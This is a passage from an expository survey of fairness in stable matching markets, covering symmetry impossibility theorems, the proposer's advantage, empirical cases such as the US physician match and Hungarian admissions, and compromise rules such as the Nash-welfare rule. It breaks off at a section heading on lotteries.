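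Bubboloni and colleagues later proved the theorem again with group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. They extend Example 2 directly to larger markets. Everyone numbered 4 or higher ranks the person with the same number on the other side first, and the original six put all the additional people last. Any stable matching must then pair a4 with b4, a5 with b5 and so on, which leaves the same six possibilities for the first three people on each side.

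### Full symmetry and the last choice

In the results so far, the label axioms conflict with stability or with maximin optimality. Bubboloni and colleagues required only that a rule be fully symmetric, meaning that it satisfies both label axioms. Their main theorem is that such a rule exists if and only if the number of people on each side is odd.

The even case is easiest to see with two people on each side. In the smallest conflict described earlier, a1 ranks b1 above b2, a2 ranks b2 above b1, b1 ranks a2 above a1, and b2 ranks a1 above a2. Suppose we rename a1 as b1, b1 as a2, a2 as b2, and b2 as a1. The new b1 is the old a1, who preferred the old b1, now called a2, over the old b2, now called a1. So the new b1 ranks a2 above a1, just as the old b1 did. The other three rankings also stay the same, so the profile is unchanged.

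There are only two matchings. The renaming turns a1–b1, a2–b2 into b1–a2, b2–a1, which is the other matching, and vice versa. A fully symmetric rule would have to return a matching that the renaming leaves unchanged. Neither matching qualifies, so the rule has nothing it can return, even if we don't require the result to be stable or good for anyone.

Seating everyone around a circular table shows why it matters whether the number of people on each side, n, is odd or even. Suppose applicants and employers sit in alternating seats, and everyone ranks the people on the other side by how many seats away they are, counting clockwise. If everybody moves one seat clockwise and takes the name that belongs to the new seat, the profile is unchanged, so a symmetric matching must be unchanged too. This means that if one person's partner sits k seats clockwise, everyone's partner does. Since a partner's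 partner is the original person, two steps of k seats must make one full circle of 2n seats, so everyone's partner sits directly opposite, n seats away. That person is on the other side of the market when n is odd but on the same side when n is even, so no symmetric matching exists for even n. With the seating order a1, b1, a2, b2, the rankings are exactly those of the profile for two people a side.

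When each side has an odd number of people, Bubboloni and colleagues have to show that every profile has some matching that its symmetries leave unchanged. A relabelling that preserves a profile can't keep one person's name and change another's. If a1 keeps their name, their ranking must also stay the same, so every member of B keeps their name, and the rankings of B in turn fix every name in A. So these relabellings divide the people into groups of equal size, whose members can take one another's places.

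If none of these relabellings exchanges the sides, each group lies within one side, and the groups in A can be paired with the groups in B. If some of them exchange the sides, each group contains equal numbers from both. When n is odd, one of these relabellings swaps people in pairs across the sides, and one chosen person in each group can be matched with the person they swap with. In both cases, applying the relabellings to one initial pair from each group, or from each pair of groups, produces all the other pairs, and the resulting matching has the required symmetry.

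A fully symmetric rule therefore exists for 1,001 applicants and 1,001 employers but not for 1,000 of each. Even so, the rule for 1,001 of each would be a poor one, for the reason shown in Example 2.

Full symmetry leaves only one matching available in Example 2. Gender indifference has already excluded the two stable ones. Renaming a1 as a2, a2 as a3 and a3 as a1, and doing the same on side B, leaves every ranking unchanged, so peer indifference requires the matching to stay unchanged too. But the renaming turns a1–b1, a2–b3, a3–b2 into a2–b2, a3–b1, a1–b3, which is a different matching. Peer indifference therefore excludes it, along with the other two matchings that have only one pair of equal numbers. The only matching left is a1–b1, a2–b2, a3–b3, which gives all six people their last choice.

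This works for any odd number of people per side, from three up. If everyone sits around the table again and ranks the person directly opposite last and the rest of the other side by distance, moving everyone one place still preserves the profile. The rule must therefore still pair people who sit opposite each other, so everyone gets their last choice. Example 2 has six seats, in the order a1, b2, a3, b1, a2, b3. In Example 1 the order is a1, b1, a2, b2, a3, b3, and the person opposite is everyone's second choice, so the same reasoning leads to the compromise matching.

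Bubboloni and colleagues combine the two cases in a second theorem and prove that no fully symmetric rule of any size satisfies minimal optimality. This means that no such rule can guarantee, for every profile, that even one person avoids their last choice. If people are allowed to stay single, a rule can be fully symmetric by leaving everyone unmatched, but they show that no fully symmetric rule is Pareto optimal. A Pareto optimal rule always returns a matching from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

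In Example 2, all six people would prefer either stable matching to the symmetric one, which is a reason to doubt full symmetry as an ideal when a rule must return one matching. Rawls's thought experiment, the basis of the case for ignoring labels, leads to the same preference. Someone who didn't know whether they would be an applicant or an employer would choose either stable matching over the symmetric one, since it guarantees at least a second choice.

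### Which conditions can a rule still meet?

Peer indifference on its own is compatible with stability, because deferred acceptance satisfies both. Gender indifference is harder to satisfy, and Bubboloni and colleagues also studied how good a rule can be if it satisfies gender indifference but not peer indifference.

A rule that treats the two sides alike can be stable when each side has two people. Exchanging a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 leaves both possible matchings unchanged, so a profile that is its own mirror image does not restrict the rule. For any other profile, the rule can choose a stable matching, then choose the mirrored matching for the mirror-image profile. For example, it can favour the applicants in the smallest conflict if it favours the employers when the sides exchange rankings. A stable rule for two people a side is automatically maximin optimal, so three of the four original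 axioms, all except peer indifference, are compatible at this size.

Bubboloni and colleagues prove that, for markets of every size, a gender-indifferent rule can be weakly Pareto optimal, which means that no other matching would make every person better off. A matching meets this condition if at least one person gets their first choice, since that person can't do any better. On a profile that is its own mirror image, the construction gives a1 their first choice, say b2. By symmetry, b1's first choice is a2, so b1 gets a2. Everyone else is matched with the person of the same number on the other side, so this matching treats the two sides alike.

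Bubboloni and colleagues left open whether full Pareto optimality is possible when each side has three or more people. Repeating their construction shows that it is. After a1 and b1 have received their first choices, the applicant and the employer with the lowest remaining number take their favourites among those who are left, and this continues until nobody remains. Any matching in which nobody does worse must give a1 and b1 the same partners. The next two people to choose then face the same options as before, so they must also keep their partners, and so on to the end. Such a matching is therefore identical to the one constructed, which is Pareto optimal. When a profile differs from its mirror image, the rule can choose a Pareto-optimal matching for one and mirror it for the other.

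In Example 2 this rule returns a1–b2, a2–b1, a3–b3. Nobody can gain without someone else losing, but a3 and b3 both get their last choice, and a3 and b2 form a blocking pair. The result also depends heavily on how the participants are numbered, since the rule always serves a1 and b1 first. The rule is even-handed between the two sides but not within each side.

Gender indifference is also possible if the rule only has to be top-stable, meaning that it must pair any two people who rank each other first. Endriss used a solver to show this for three people a side, and a simple construction shows it for any number. On a profile that is its own mirror image, the rule pairs everyone who is in a mutual first choice, then pairs the rest by number. However, top-stability prevents only the most tempting defections. Example 2 has no mutual first choices, so this rule would pair everyone by number and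 give them all their last choice. Endriss also proved that with three or more people a side, no top-stable rule makes truth-telling the best policy for everyone, which strengthens Roth's theorem of 1982.

The table sums up the results for rules that return one matching for every profile, with at least two people on each side.

| Conditions | Does a rule exist? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and peer indifference | Yes, for every size | Deferred acceptance |
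| Stability and maximin optimality | Only with two a side | The profile in which a2 and b2 are left over |
| Stability and gender indifference | Only with two a side | Endriss; Bubboloni and colleagues |
| Maximin optimality and gender indifference | Only with two a side | Example 2 |
| Top-stability and gender indifference | Yes, for every size | Pair mutual first choices, then equal numbers |
| Pareto optimality and gender indifference | Yes, for every size | The lowest remaining numbers choose first |
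| Gender indifference and peer indifference (full symmetry) | Only for odd sizes | Bubboloni and colleagues |
| Full symmetry, with at least one person always avoiding their last choice | Never | Bubboloni and colleagues |
| Full symmetry and stability, with maximin optimality applied only among stable matchings | Never | Example 2 for three or more a side; the smallest conflict for two |
| All four axioms of 1989 | Never | Masarani and Gokturk |

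## How often does the conflict arise, and how much is at stake?

Example 2 proves that no rule is both stable and gender-indifferent, but the profiles that produce this contradiction are extremely rare. When a rule favours one side, the other side's loss can range from nothing to more than a hundred places in the average person's ranking, depending on the market.

### How rare is the contradiction?

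The conflict can arise only when a profile is its own mirror image, meaning that it stays the same when the two sides exchange places. For any other profile, a rule can choose a stable matching and use the mirrored matching for the mirror image. The mirrored matching is also stable, because any pair that blocked it would correspond to a pair that blocked the original.

One such rule adapts the signatures of Pini and colleagues, but depends on how people are numbered. It joins each side's rankings, in order, into a single number, and the side with the larger number proposes. In Example 1, side A's number is 123231312 and side B's is 231312123, so B proposes. The two numbers are equal only when the profile is its own mirror image.

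In such a profile, side A's rankings determine side B's. Each of the n members of A has n! possible rankings, so (n!)ⁿ of the (n!)²ⁿ possible profiles are of this kind. If every profile is equally likely, the chance of getting one of them is 1 in (n!)ⁿ, which is 1 in 216 with three people a side, 1 in 331,776 with four, and about 1 in 25 billion with five.

Most of these profiles cause no conflict either, because they have a stable matching that is its own mirror image. Suppose there are three people on each side. If a1 ranks b2 first and a2 ranks b1 first, then b2 also ranks a1 first and b1 ranks a2 first, so the rule can pair a1 with b2, a2 with b1 and a3 with b3. If a1 and b1 rank each other first, the rule can pair them, and either way of matching the other four people is its own mirror image. The same reasoning works for the other numbered pairs and leaves 16 of the 216 profiles, in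 which the first choices run in a circle. Checking those 16 shows that 14 also have a suitable matching. The other two are Example 2 and the version of it that Bade and Root use. Stability and gender indifference therefore conflict on two of the 46,656 profiles. If we require full symmetry instead, the number rises to 12, all of them Example 2 with the names changed.

For stability and gender indifference, the theorem rests on a coincidence that no real market will produce. Changing one person's ranking is enough to remove the contradiction.

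With three people on each side, at least 1 in 72 preference profiles has no matching that is both stable and maximin optimal. This bound comes from profiles in which the members of two pairs rank each other first and the two people left over rank each other last. Any stable matching must keep those two pairs together, so the two left over get their third choice. There are nine ways to choose the two left over, two ways to pair the others, and 64 ways to fill in the remaining rankings, which gives 1,152 such profiles. In 648 of them, out of 46,656 possible profiles overall, some other matching would spare everyone their third choice. The bound counts only this kind of conflict.

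A rule that avoids the contradiction can still produce lopsided results. On Example 1, the rule that compares the two numbers satisfies gender indifference but gives everyone in A their last choice, although a stable compromise exists.

### The proposer's advantage in a balanced market

Theorists estimate the usual size of the advantage by studying random markets, in which each person's ranking is drawn independently and every ranking is equally likely. *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno, 2017) summarises the results of Pittel and of Knuth, Motwani and Pittel for markets with n people on each side. In large markets, the average rank that proposers give their partners is about log n (the natural logarithm), while the average rank that receivers give theirs is about n/log n.

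A rough argument explains both figures. When side A proposes, the procedure ends once every member of B has had an offer. Offers go to members of B more or less at random, and it takes about n log n random offers to reach all n of them. Each proposer therefore makes about log n offers on average, working down their list from the top, and ends up with roughly their log n-th choice. Each receiver also gets about log n offers and keeps the best. The best of log n people picked at random from n typically ranks around n/log n on the receiver's list.

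With 1,000 people a side, these formulas give average ranks of about 7 and 145. In simulations by Ashlagi and colleagues, side A's average rank was 7.4 when A proposed and 137.3 when B did. The sex-equality cost, which is the difference between the two sides' summed ranks, is therefore about 130,000. About 94.5 percent of people had more than one possible partner across the stable matchings. The gap grows with the market. The averages were 5.0 and 20.3 with 100 people a side, and 9.1 and 560.2 with 5,000.

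With 1,000 a side, the two averages multiply to 1,016 (7.4 times 137.3), which is roughly n. *The Influence of One Strategic Agent on the Core of Stable Matchings* (2018) calls this relation the hyperbola rule and associates fairness between the sides with both averages being near √n. Here, both sides would then get about their 32nd choice on average. The proposers would lose about 25 places on average, and the receivers would gain more than 100.

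How much those places matter depends on how quickly utility falls as people move down their lists. Someone's 137th choice out of 1,000 is still in the top 14 percent of their list. As n grows, both sides' averages approach the top of their lists in percentage terms, but Ashlagi and colleagues calculate that the receivers' average reaches the top 1 percent only when n is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. *Two-Sided Matching Markets with Correlated Random Preferences* (2019) describes a model by Lee in which people have random utilities for their partners and get almost the same utility in every stable matching. If each further place lowers utility by the same amount, the gap is very large. We can't tell from rankings alone which assumption is closer to the truth.

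### What one extra person changes

Ashlagi and colleagues then made the two sides unequal in size. The table gives their simulated averages for 1,000 people in A, excluding anyone without a partner.

| People in B | A's average rank when A proposes | A's average rank when B proposes | Members of A with several stable partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 203.8 | 207.5 | 1.9% |
| 999 | 136.2 | 155.1 | 12.3% |
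| 1,000 | 7.4 | 137.3 | 94.5% |
| 1,001 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 12.2% |
| 1,010 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 2.0% |

When A and B are the same size, changing which side proposes shifts the average rank that A's members give their partners by 130 places. Adding one person to B reduces that difference to one place. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that in large random markets, any imbalance leaves almost everyone with only one possible stable partner.

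One person in 2,001 can have this effect because the same member of B stays unmatched in every stable matching and would accept anyone. A matching is therefore stable only if nobody in A prefers this leftover person to their own partner. When members of A get their 137th choice on average, well over 100 of them would prefer a typical member of B to their own partner, compared with only about six when they get their seventh choice. The condition therefore rules out most of the stable matchings that the market would have without the extra person, and those that remain are close to the best for A.

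When one side is larger, the designer can no longer choose which side to favor, but the sides still fare unequally. With 1,000 people in A and 1,001 in B, the formulas give members of A about their seventh choice and members of B about their 145th, whichever side proposes. This is as lopsided as the balanced market at its worst, and no stable rule can change it much. A larger surplus widens the gap. With 5 percent more people in B, members of A get roughly their third choice, while matched members of B do only about twice as well as they would with a random partner.

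The total numbers can also be misleading. Suppose there are 41 people in A and 40 in B, and everyone in B ranks the same member of A last. That person has no effect on the other 80, who form a balanced market with a wide choice of stable matchings. In another example from Ashlagi and colleagues, 30 workers face 40 firms, and every worker prefers any of the 20 top firms to any of the rest. Although workers are scarcer overall, the top firms in effect choose among all 30, and only the ten left over get to choose among the remaining firms.

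### How many doctors would get a different job?

In the mid-1990s, student groups complained that the algorithm used by the American clearinghouse for new doctors favoured hospitals. The clearinghouse's board commissioned a new algorithm, in which applicants propose, and a comparison with the old one. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) reported the results of running both algorithms on the rankings that applicants and hospitals had submitted.

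Changing which side proposed affected about 1 in 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants a year: 20 in 1987, 16 in 1993, 20 in 1994, 14 in 1995 and 21 in 1996. Of these 91 people, 65 did better when applicants proposed and 26 did worse. In a simple market none would have done worse, but this one has complications such as couples who want jobs near each other. For 52 of the 91, the difference was a single place in their ranking.

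The market for thoracic surgeons has no such complications. The switch would have affected four applicants there in five years, and in three of those years both algorithms produced the same matching.

The choice of algorithm may affect few people but still matter a lot to each of them. Roth and Peranson recount an argument from the debate that a hospital might see little difference between its 7th and 17th candidates, while an applicant would know very well whether they preferred Seattle or Miami. This argument helped persuade the board to adopt the applicant-proposing algorithm, which the clearinghouse first used in 1998.

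Roth and Peranson traced the small numbers mainly to the limited number of interviews. Applicants and hospitals generally rank only those they have interviewed, which rules out most of the rearrangements that could produce another stable matching. In simulated markets with random preferences and 1,000 participants on each side, over 90 percent of applicants had different partners in different stable matchings when everyone could rank everyone on the other side. With 15 interviews per applicant and more than 10,000 positions, the share was below 0.1 percent.

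These simulations also address a doubt about the data. *Fragile Stable Matchings* (2024) points out that in some markets such evidence comes from reported preferences, and alternative stable matchings could disappear from the data if applicants had already adjusted their rankings strategically. The simulations used known true preferences, and the numbers were about as small. The comparison still takes the interviews as given, so it can't detect a disadvantage that arises earlier, when hospitals decide whom to invite.

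Short preference lists may also protect the larger side. *The Competition for Partners in Matching Markets* (2020) finds that a small imbalance gives the smaller side no great advantage when the average list is short compared with (log n)², even when the lists are long enough to connect the market well. *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets with Partial Preferences* (Potukuchi and Singh, 2025) establishes when imbalance has its full effect in markets with partial lists.

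### When people agree about who is best

The stakes are also lower when the members of one side agree on how to rank the other. If all applicants rank the employers identically, there is only one stable matching. The top employer gets its favourite applicant, the next gets its favourite among the rest, and so on.

Wang (2026), in *Random Matching Markets with Correlated Preferences*, proves that much less agreement is enough in a large market. In this model, people start from a common order of the candidates, and each person's ranking is a random distortion of it. Each pair of candidates that a ranking reverses multiplies that ranking's probability by φ. When φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely, and when φ is 0, everyone agrees. For any fixed φ below 1, the ratio between a side's average rank for its partners in its worst stable matching and in its best one tends to 1 as the market grows.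 The ratio between the two sides' averages also tends to 1, even if one side is larger. By contrast, with uniformly random rankings and n people on each side, the ratio between a side's worst and best averages grows like n/(log n)².

Wang describes this as the effect of even weak correlation, but people's rankings in the model agree more closely than that suggests. With φ = 0.9 and 1,000 candidates, the chance that someone ranks a given candidate 50 or more places from the candidate's position in the common order is at most about 1 percent, by a bound that Wang uses. People may disagree about candidates who are close together in that order, but rarely about those who are far apart. The model therefore doesn't fit tastes that differ from person to person across the whole list, as they might on a dating site.

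In Wang's result, the two sides fare equally, but neither does especially well. Both end up with an average rank of about n/2, because people who want the same partners can't all have them. Wang also cites a proof by Hoffman, Levy and Mossel that the number of stable matchings grows exponentially with the size of the market under this model, so that number is a poor guide to how much the choice among them matters.

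### Where a real choice remains

The choice of proposer therefore matters most when the two sides are equal in number, tastes vary widely and everyone ranks many people. A test of a learned matcher on balanced markets with uniformly random rankings meets all these conditions, so it may measure a far larger gap between the sides than a real clearinghouse would produce. In 2017, Ashlagi and colleagues knew of no evidence of a real market with a large set of stable matchings. They listed school choice in Boston, online dating and the Indian marriage market among the markets where researchers had reported only one stable matching.

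There are theoretical exceptions. *Large random matching markets with localized preference structures can exhibit large cores* (Rheingans-Yoo, 2024) models markets in which preferences have a local structure, like the ties in a "small-world" network. The differences between stable matchings remain substantial even when these markets are large and unbalanced.

College admissions in Hungary are another kind of exception. *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* (Biró, Hassidim and colleagues, 2020) studies the 2007 admissions round, which had 108,854 applicants. The clearinghouse used deferred acceptance with the colleges proposing. If the students had proposed instead, eight applicants would have got a place they preferred, and nobody else's result would have changed. To check that short lists weren't hiding a larger effect, the researchers added six random programmes to every applicant's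 list and repeated the calculation 100 times. On average, only about seven applicants could have gained by lying about their preferences.

Hungarian applicants rank financial terms as well as programmes, which creates stable matchings that deferred acceptance never produces. Suppose a college has one state-funded place and one self-funded place. A rich student would attend with or without funding, but a poor student would attend only with it. Deferred acceptance gives the funded place to the rich student, whom the college ranks higher, and the poor student gets no place. The matching in which the rich student pays and the poor student gets the funding is also stable, because the college would rather fill both places.

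Biró and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for such exchanges nationwide. Compared with the actual procedure, it would have given 4,798 applicants a place they preferred and 4,260 a worse one or none, and it would have admitted 1,558 more students in total. Disadvantaged applicants made up 6.0 percent of those who would have gained and 2.5 percent of those who would have lost. This conflict is among applicants, and comparing the two versions of deferred acceptance would not have shown it. The algorithm would be hard to use in practice because a rich student could keep the funding by claiming to be unwilling to pay.

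## Can a compromise rule or a lottery restore fairness?

Example 1 has an obvious compromise, the stable matching that gives everyone their second choice, but deferred acceptance never finds it. A better rule could compare all the stable matchings, pick one by some measure of how well people do, and break any ties by lottery.

### Measures of compromise

For a matching M, let P(M) be the sum of the ranks that the members of A give their partners, and let Q(M) be the same sum for B. Five choices among the stable matchings are common:

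- The egalitarian stable matching minimises P(M) + Q(M).
- The minimum-regret stable matching minimises the worst rank that anyone gives their partner. It is the Rawlsian stable matching under another name.
- The sex-equal stable matching minimises |P(M) − Q(M)|, the sex-equality cost.
- The balanced stable matching minimises max(P(M), Q(M)), the total of whichever side does worse.
- The median stable matching gives everyone the middle one of their partners in all the stable matchings, listed from best to worst, with repeats.

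The word "egalitarian" is misleading, since the rule minimizes the total cost regardless of who bears it. Gupta, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Balanced Stable Marriage*, also distinguish sex-equal matchings from balanced ones. A sex-equal rule would choose totals of 40 and 40 over totals of 20 and 25, although both sides do worse, while a balanced rule would choose 20 and 25. The balance cost is half the sum of the egalitarian and sex-equality costs, so it depends on both the total and the gap between the two sides. Gupta and colleagues mention a family of markets, constructed by Eric McDermid, in which no stable matching is both sex-equal and balanced.

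The costs of the stable matchings in the two examples are as follows.

| Stable matching | P | Q | Total | Worst rank | Difference | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, best for A | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Example 1, middle | 6 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Example 1, best for B | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Example 2, best for A | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Example 2, best for B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

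In Example 1, every measure except the total picks the middle matching, which is also the median. The total is 12 in all three matchings, because side B gains as many places as side A loses.

That tie arises because the example is small. In the earlier random markets with 1,000 people a side, the two sides' average ranks add up to about 145 at either extreme, but to only about 64 when both averages are near 32. Minimising the total there should bring the two averages close together, even though the total doesn't distinguish between the sides.

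In Example 2, the two stable matchings mirror each other, so any measure that treats the sides alike must give both the same value. The median doesn't choose between them either because, as Klaus and Klijn point out, a unique median is guaranteed only when the number of stable matchings is odd. The impossibility therefore applies to the tie-break. Nothing in the preferences can break the tie, so the rule has to use either the letters A and B or chance.

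### Rotations

Listing all the stable matchings is often impractical. A market with 40 people on each side could consist of 20 independent copies of the smallest conflict, each with two stable outcomes, giving 2²⁰ stable matchings, over a million. Algorithms therefore work with rotations, the steps from one stable matching to the next.

In a stable matching, each member of A looks down their list, past their current partner, for the first member of B who would prefer them to that person's own partner. If a1 finds a2's partner in this way, a2 finds a3's partner, and a3 finds a1's partner, the three form a cycle, and all move at once to the partner they found. The result is another stable matching, in which the three members of A are worse off and their new partners are better off.

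In Example 1, the first rotation moves a1 from b1 to b2, a2 from b2 to b3 and a3 from b3 to b1, which gives everyone their second choice. A second rotation, which can only happen after the first, gives everyone in B their first choice.

A larger example comes from *Fair Stable Matching*, with the names changed to fit the notation here.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b3 | b2 | b5 | b1 | b4 |
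| a2 | b1 | b5 | b2 | b4 | b3 |
| a3 | b4 | b3 | b1 | b2 | b5 |
| a4 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b1 | b5 |
| a5 | b2 | b3 | b5 | b1 | b4 |
| b1 | a3 | a1 | a5 | a2 | a4 |
| b2 | a1 | a3 | a4 | a2 | a5 |
| b3 | a4 | a1 | a2 | a5 | a3 |
| b4 | a4 | a1 | a2 | a5 | a3 |
| b5 | a3 | a4 | a1 | a2 | a5 |

The best stable matching for A is a1–b3, a2–b1, a3–b4, a4–b2, a5–b5. Three rotations lead from it to the other stable matchings. In rotation R, a1 and a4 trade partners; in S, a2 and a5 do; and in T, a3 and a5 do. R can happen at any time, but T can happen only after S, because a5 must first be matched with b1. Each stable matching corresponds to a set of rotations that includes every rotation the others in the set depend on, so this market has six stable matchings. The last column of the table gives the product of everyone's utilities, where a first choice is worth 5 and a last choice 1.

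| Rotations performed | P | Q | Total | Difference | Larger sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 19 | 26 | 12 | 19 | 45,000 |
| R | 9 | 16 | 25 | 7 | 16 | 60,000 |
| S | 9 | 17 | 26 | 8 | 17 | 72,000 |
| R, S | 11 | 14 | 25 | 3 | 14 | 96,000 |
| S, T | 12 | 14 | 26 | 2 | 14 | 72,000 |
| R, S, T | 14 | 11 | 25 | 3 | 14 | 96,000 |

All six leave somebody with their last choice, so the minimum-regret measure can't choose between them. Only the sex-equality cost picks a single winner.

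### Why some compromises are hard to compute

Each rotation changes the total of the ranks by a fixed amount, regardless of which other rotations have been applied. For example, R always lowers it by 1, while S and T don't change it. Finding the egalitarian matching is therefore like choosing the most profitable set of projects when some make a loss and some require others first. The standard method represents the projects as a network of pipes and finds the cut of least total capacity that splits it in two. *WeaveNet for Approximating Two-sided Matching Problems* (Sone, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which presents a neural network that minimises some of the same quantities, gives the best running time as O(n³) for the egalitarian matching and O(n²) for the minimum-regret one.

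Every rotation raises P and lowers Q, so each one increases the gap P − Q by its own fixed amount. Minimizing the sex-equality cost means choosing rotations that bring this gap as close as possible to zero. This is like packing a bag to an exact weight when some items can go in only if others do. *On Treewidth and Stable Marriage* (2017) reports that Akiko Kato used a packing problem of this kind to prove the sex-equal problem NP-hard. A fast method for it would therefore give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that have no known fast method.

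The problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when the numbers involved are small, as ranks are. Small numbers would make the packing easy if no rotation had to come before another, so the difficulty comes from having to hit a target while respecting the order. McDermid and Robert Irving showed that even if nobody ranks more than three people, it is NP-complete to decide whether some stable matching makes the two sides' totals exactly equal.

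Sone and colleagues list finding the balanced matching as strongly NP-hard too, but the egalitarian matching is easy to find and its balance cost is at most twice the best possible. Its larger sum is at most its total, which is at most the balanced matching's total, which is at most twice the balanced matching's larger sum.

Gupta and colleagues give an exact algorithm for the balanced problem that is fast when some stable matching is close to ideal for both sides. Its running time grows exponentially with the gap between the target and the smaller of the two sides' best possible totals. In the random market with 1,000 people a side, the best total for a side is about 7,400 and a balanced matching would have totals of about 32,000, so the gap is far too large for the algorithm to be practical.

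An approximation scheme by Kazuo Iwama and colleagues has a similar drawback. For a chosen fraction ε, it either finds a stable matching whose sex-equality cost is at most ε times the lower of the two costs that deferred acceptance can produce, or reports that none exists. Its running time is O(n^(3+1/ε)), which is O(n¹³) when ε is one tenth.

The median stable matching is hard to find for another reason: it depends on how many stable matchings there are. *Deferred Acceptance with Compensation Chains* (Dworczak, 2017) cites Christine Cheng's proof that finding it is NP-hard in some cases.

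These results apply to the worst cases. For random markets with 25 people on each side, *Fair Stable Matching* found the sex-equal matching by checking every stable matching, and all the paper's experiments took six and a half hours on an ordinary laptop.

### The Nash-welfare rule

Rasheed, Desai, Ghalme and Gujar proposed a different objective in *Fair Stable Matching*, which appeared in September 2026. They give each person a utility of n + 1 minus the rank of their partner, so a first choice is worth n and a last choice 1. The Nash social welfare of a matching is the geometric mean of these utilities,

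NSW(M) = (product of all 2n utilities)^(1/2n),

and their rule returns a stable matching that maximises it. A product favours even shares, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. In Example 1, the middle matching has a product of 2⁶ = 64, while each extreme has 3³ × 1³ = 27. The rule therefore finds the compromise that the total of the ranks misses.

It is also much easier to compute than the sex-equal matching. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each rotation changes the objective by a fixed amount,

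w(ρ) = sum of log(utility after ρ ÷ utility before ρ),

taken over everyone in the rotation ρ. In Example 1, the first rotation multiplies the product by 64/27 and the second by 27/64, so the algorithm performs the first and stops. The choice of rotations is the same project problem as before with new weights. The old method relied on whole-number weights, and logarithms aren't whole numbers, so the authors use a different algorithm to cut the network. The running time is O(n⁴ log n). Doubling the market makes the work a little over 16 times as great.

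They use the five-person market above to illustrate the rule's advantages. They compare an egalitarian matching with a difference of 7, a sex-equal matching with a total of 26, and the Nash matching, which has a total of 25 and a difference of 3. But no stable matching has a total below 25, so the Nash matching is also egalitarian, and the contrast with the egalitarian rule depends on how that rule breaks ties.

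The Nash rule also has a tie here. R and S together give a product of 96,000, with sums of 11 for A and 14 for B. Adding T gives the same product, with sums of 14 for A and 11 for B. The algorithm starts from A's best stable matching and performs only the rotations that raise the product, together with any they depend on. T leaves the product unchanged, so the algorithm stops before it, which suits A. If the sides swap places, the algorithm starts from the other end and stops at the matching that suits the side now called A. This violates gender indifference on a profile that isn't its own mirror image, where a better tie-break could have avoided the violation.

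For a broader test, the authors generated 100,000 random markets with 25 people a side for each of four distributions of preferences. In one distribution, all rankings were equally likely. In the other three, some people tended to appear higher than others on everyone's lists. The authors ran the Nash, egalitarian, minimum-regret and sex-equal rules on every market and averaged each rule's score on each measure. No other rule beat the Nash rule on more than one measure. The authors then rescaled the averages to run from 0 for the best rule to 1 for the worst and drew each rule's scores as a shape on a circular chart. The Nash rule's shape had at least 93.5 percent less area than any other.

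This is good evidence that the rule performs reasonably well across the measures, but the percentage makes the improvement look larger than it is. Area grows with the square of length, so a shape with a quarter of the width and height has about 94 percent less area. The rescaling also makes every gap between the best and worst rule the same length, whether the gap is ten places in the ranking or a tenth of a place.

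The Nash rule should also behave more like the egalitarian rule as markets grow. When most people get partners near the top of a long list, their utilities are all close to n, and over such a short range the logarithm is almost a straight line. Adding up logarithms is then nearly equivalent to adding up ranks. Some evidence of this already appears in the experiments with 25 people a side, where the standard deviation of the sex-equality cost was 0.523 of its mean under the Nash rule and 0.521 under the egalitarian rule, compared with 0.597 under the sex-equal rule.

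### Procedures in which both sides propose

Deferred acceptance favours one side because only that side makes offers. If both sides can make offers, an offer can be withdrawn after it has been held. Suppose a1 proposes to b1, who holds the offer, and a1 later leaves for a better offer from b2. If b1 turned others down in the meantime, the procedure can end in an unstable matching or cycle without ending.

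Dworczak compensates b1 with an immediate extra turn. People propose one at a time, in an order fixed in advance, to the best person still available to them. Someone who rejects or leaves you is unavailable to you until they propose to you. If someone who had proposed to you leaves, you propose next. If your proposal causes another person to lose a partner who had proposed to them, that person proposes next, and so on. Dworczak proved that this procedure always ends in a stable matching, and that every stable matching can be reached with some order of turns.

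In Example 1, let the turns run a1, b1, a2, b2, a3, b3 and then repeat. First, a1 proposes to b1, who is free and accepts. Then b1 leaves a1 for a2, and a2 leaves b1 for b2. The same pattern continues until b3 is matched with a1, who then leaves for b2, a1's second choice. By now everyone's first choice has left them. Two more proposals, from b1 to a3 and from a2 to b3, complete the compromise matching. But if a1, a2 and a3 all take their turns before anyone in B, each of them gets their first choice and keeps it.

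The order of turns therefore determines who is favored, as the choice of proposer did before. Dworczak suggests drawing the order at random, which treats everyone alike, and notes that the results vary less than with a coin toss between the two extreme matchings.

*Equitable Stable Matchings in Quadratic Time*, by Tziavelis, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, presents PowerBalance, an algorithm in which the side that is currently doing better proposes in each round. This evens things out because proposers move down their lists when they are rejected, while receivers move up theirs when they accept. People accept an offer only if they like the proposer at least as much as the person they plan to propose to next. If the process hasn't finished after a set number of rounds, the algorithm completes the matching in two ways, one for each order of the sides, and keeps the better result.

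Tziavelis and colleagues tested PowerBalance on markets of up to 4,000 people a side. It was among the fastest methods but produced less equal matchings than methods that also searched nearby stable matchings. The best results came from starting with several PowerBalance matchings and improving them with rotations. Compensation chains did poorly on both the sex-equality cost and the balance cost, even when the side that was ahead had to propose.

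Neither side is ahead when PowerBalance starts, so the algorithm has to choose the starting side by its label. *Fair Procedures for Fair Stable Marriage Outcomes* acknowledges that this algorithm lacks procedural fairness and offers three slower O(n³) algorithms that treat everyone on a side alike and choose the starting side at random. In Example 2, that random choice determines which side gets its first choices.

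A compromise rule also weakens the incentive to report preferences truthfully. Dworczak notes that a stable rule makes truth-telling safe for a group of people only if it always gives each of them their best stable partner. Deferred acceptance does this for the proposing side, but a rule that sometimes chooses a stable matching between the two sides' optimal ones does it for neither.

### What a lottery can restore

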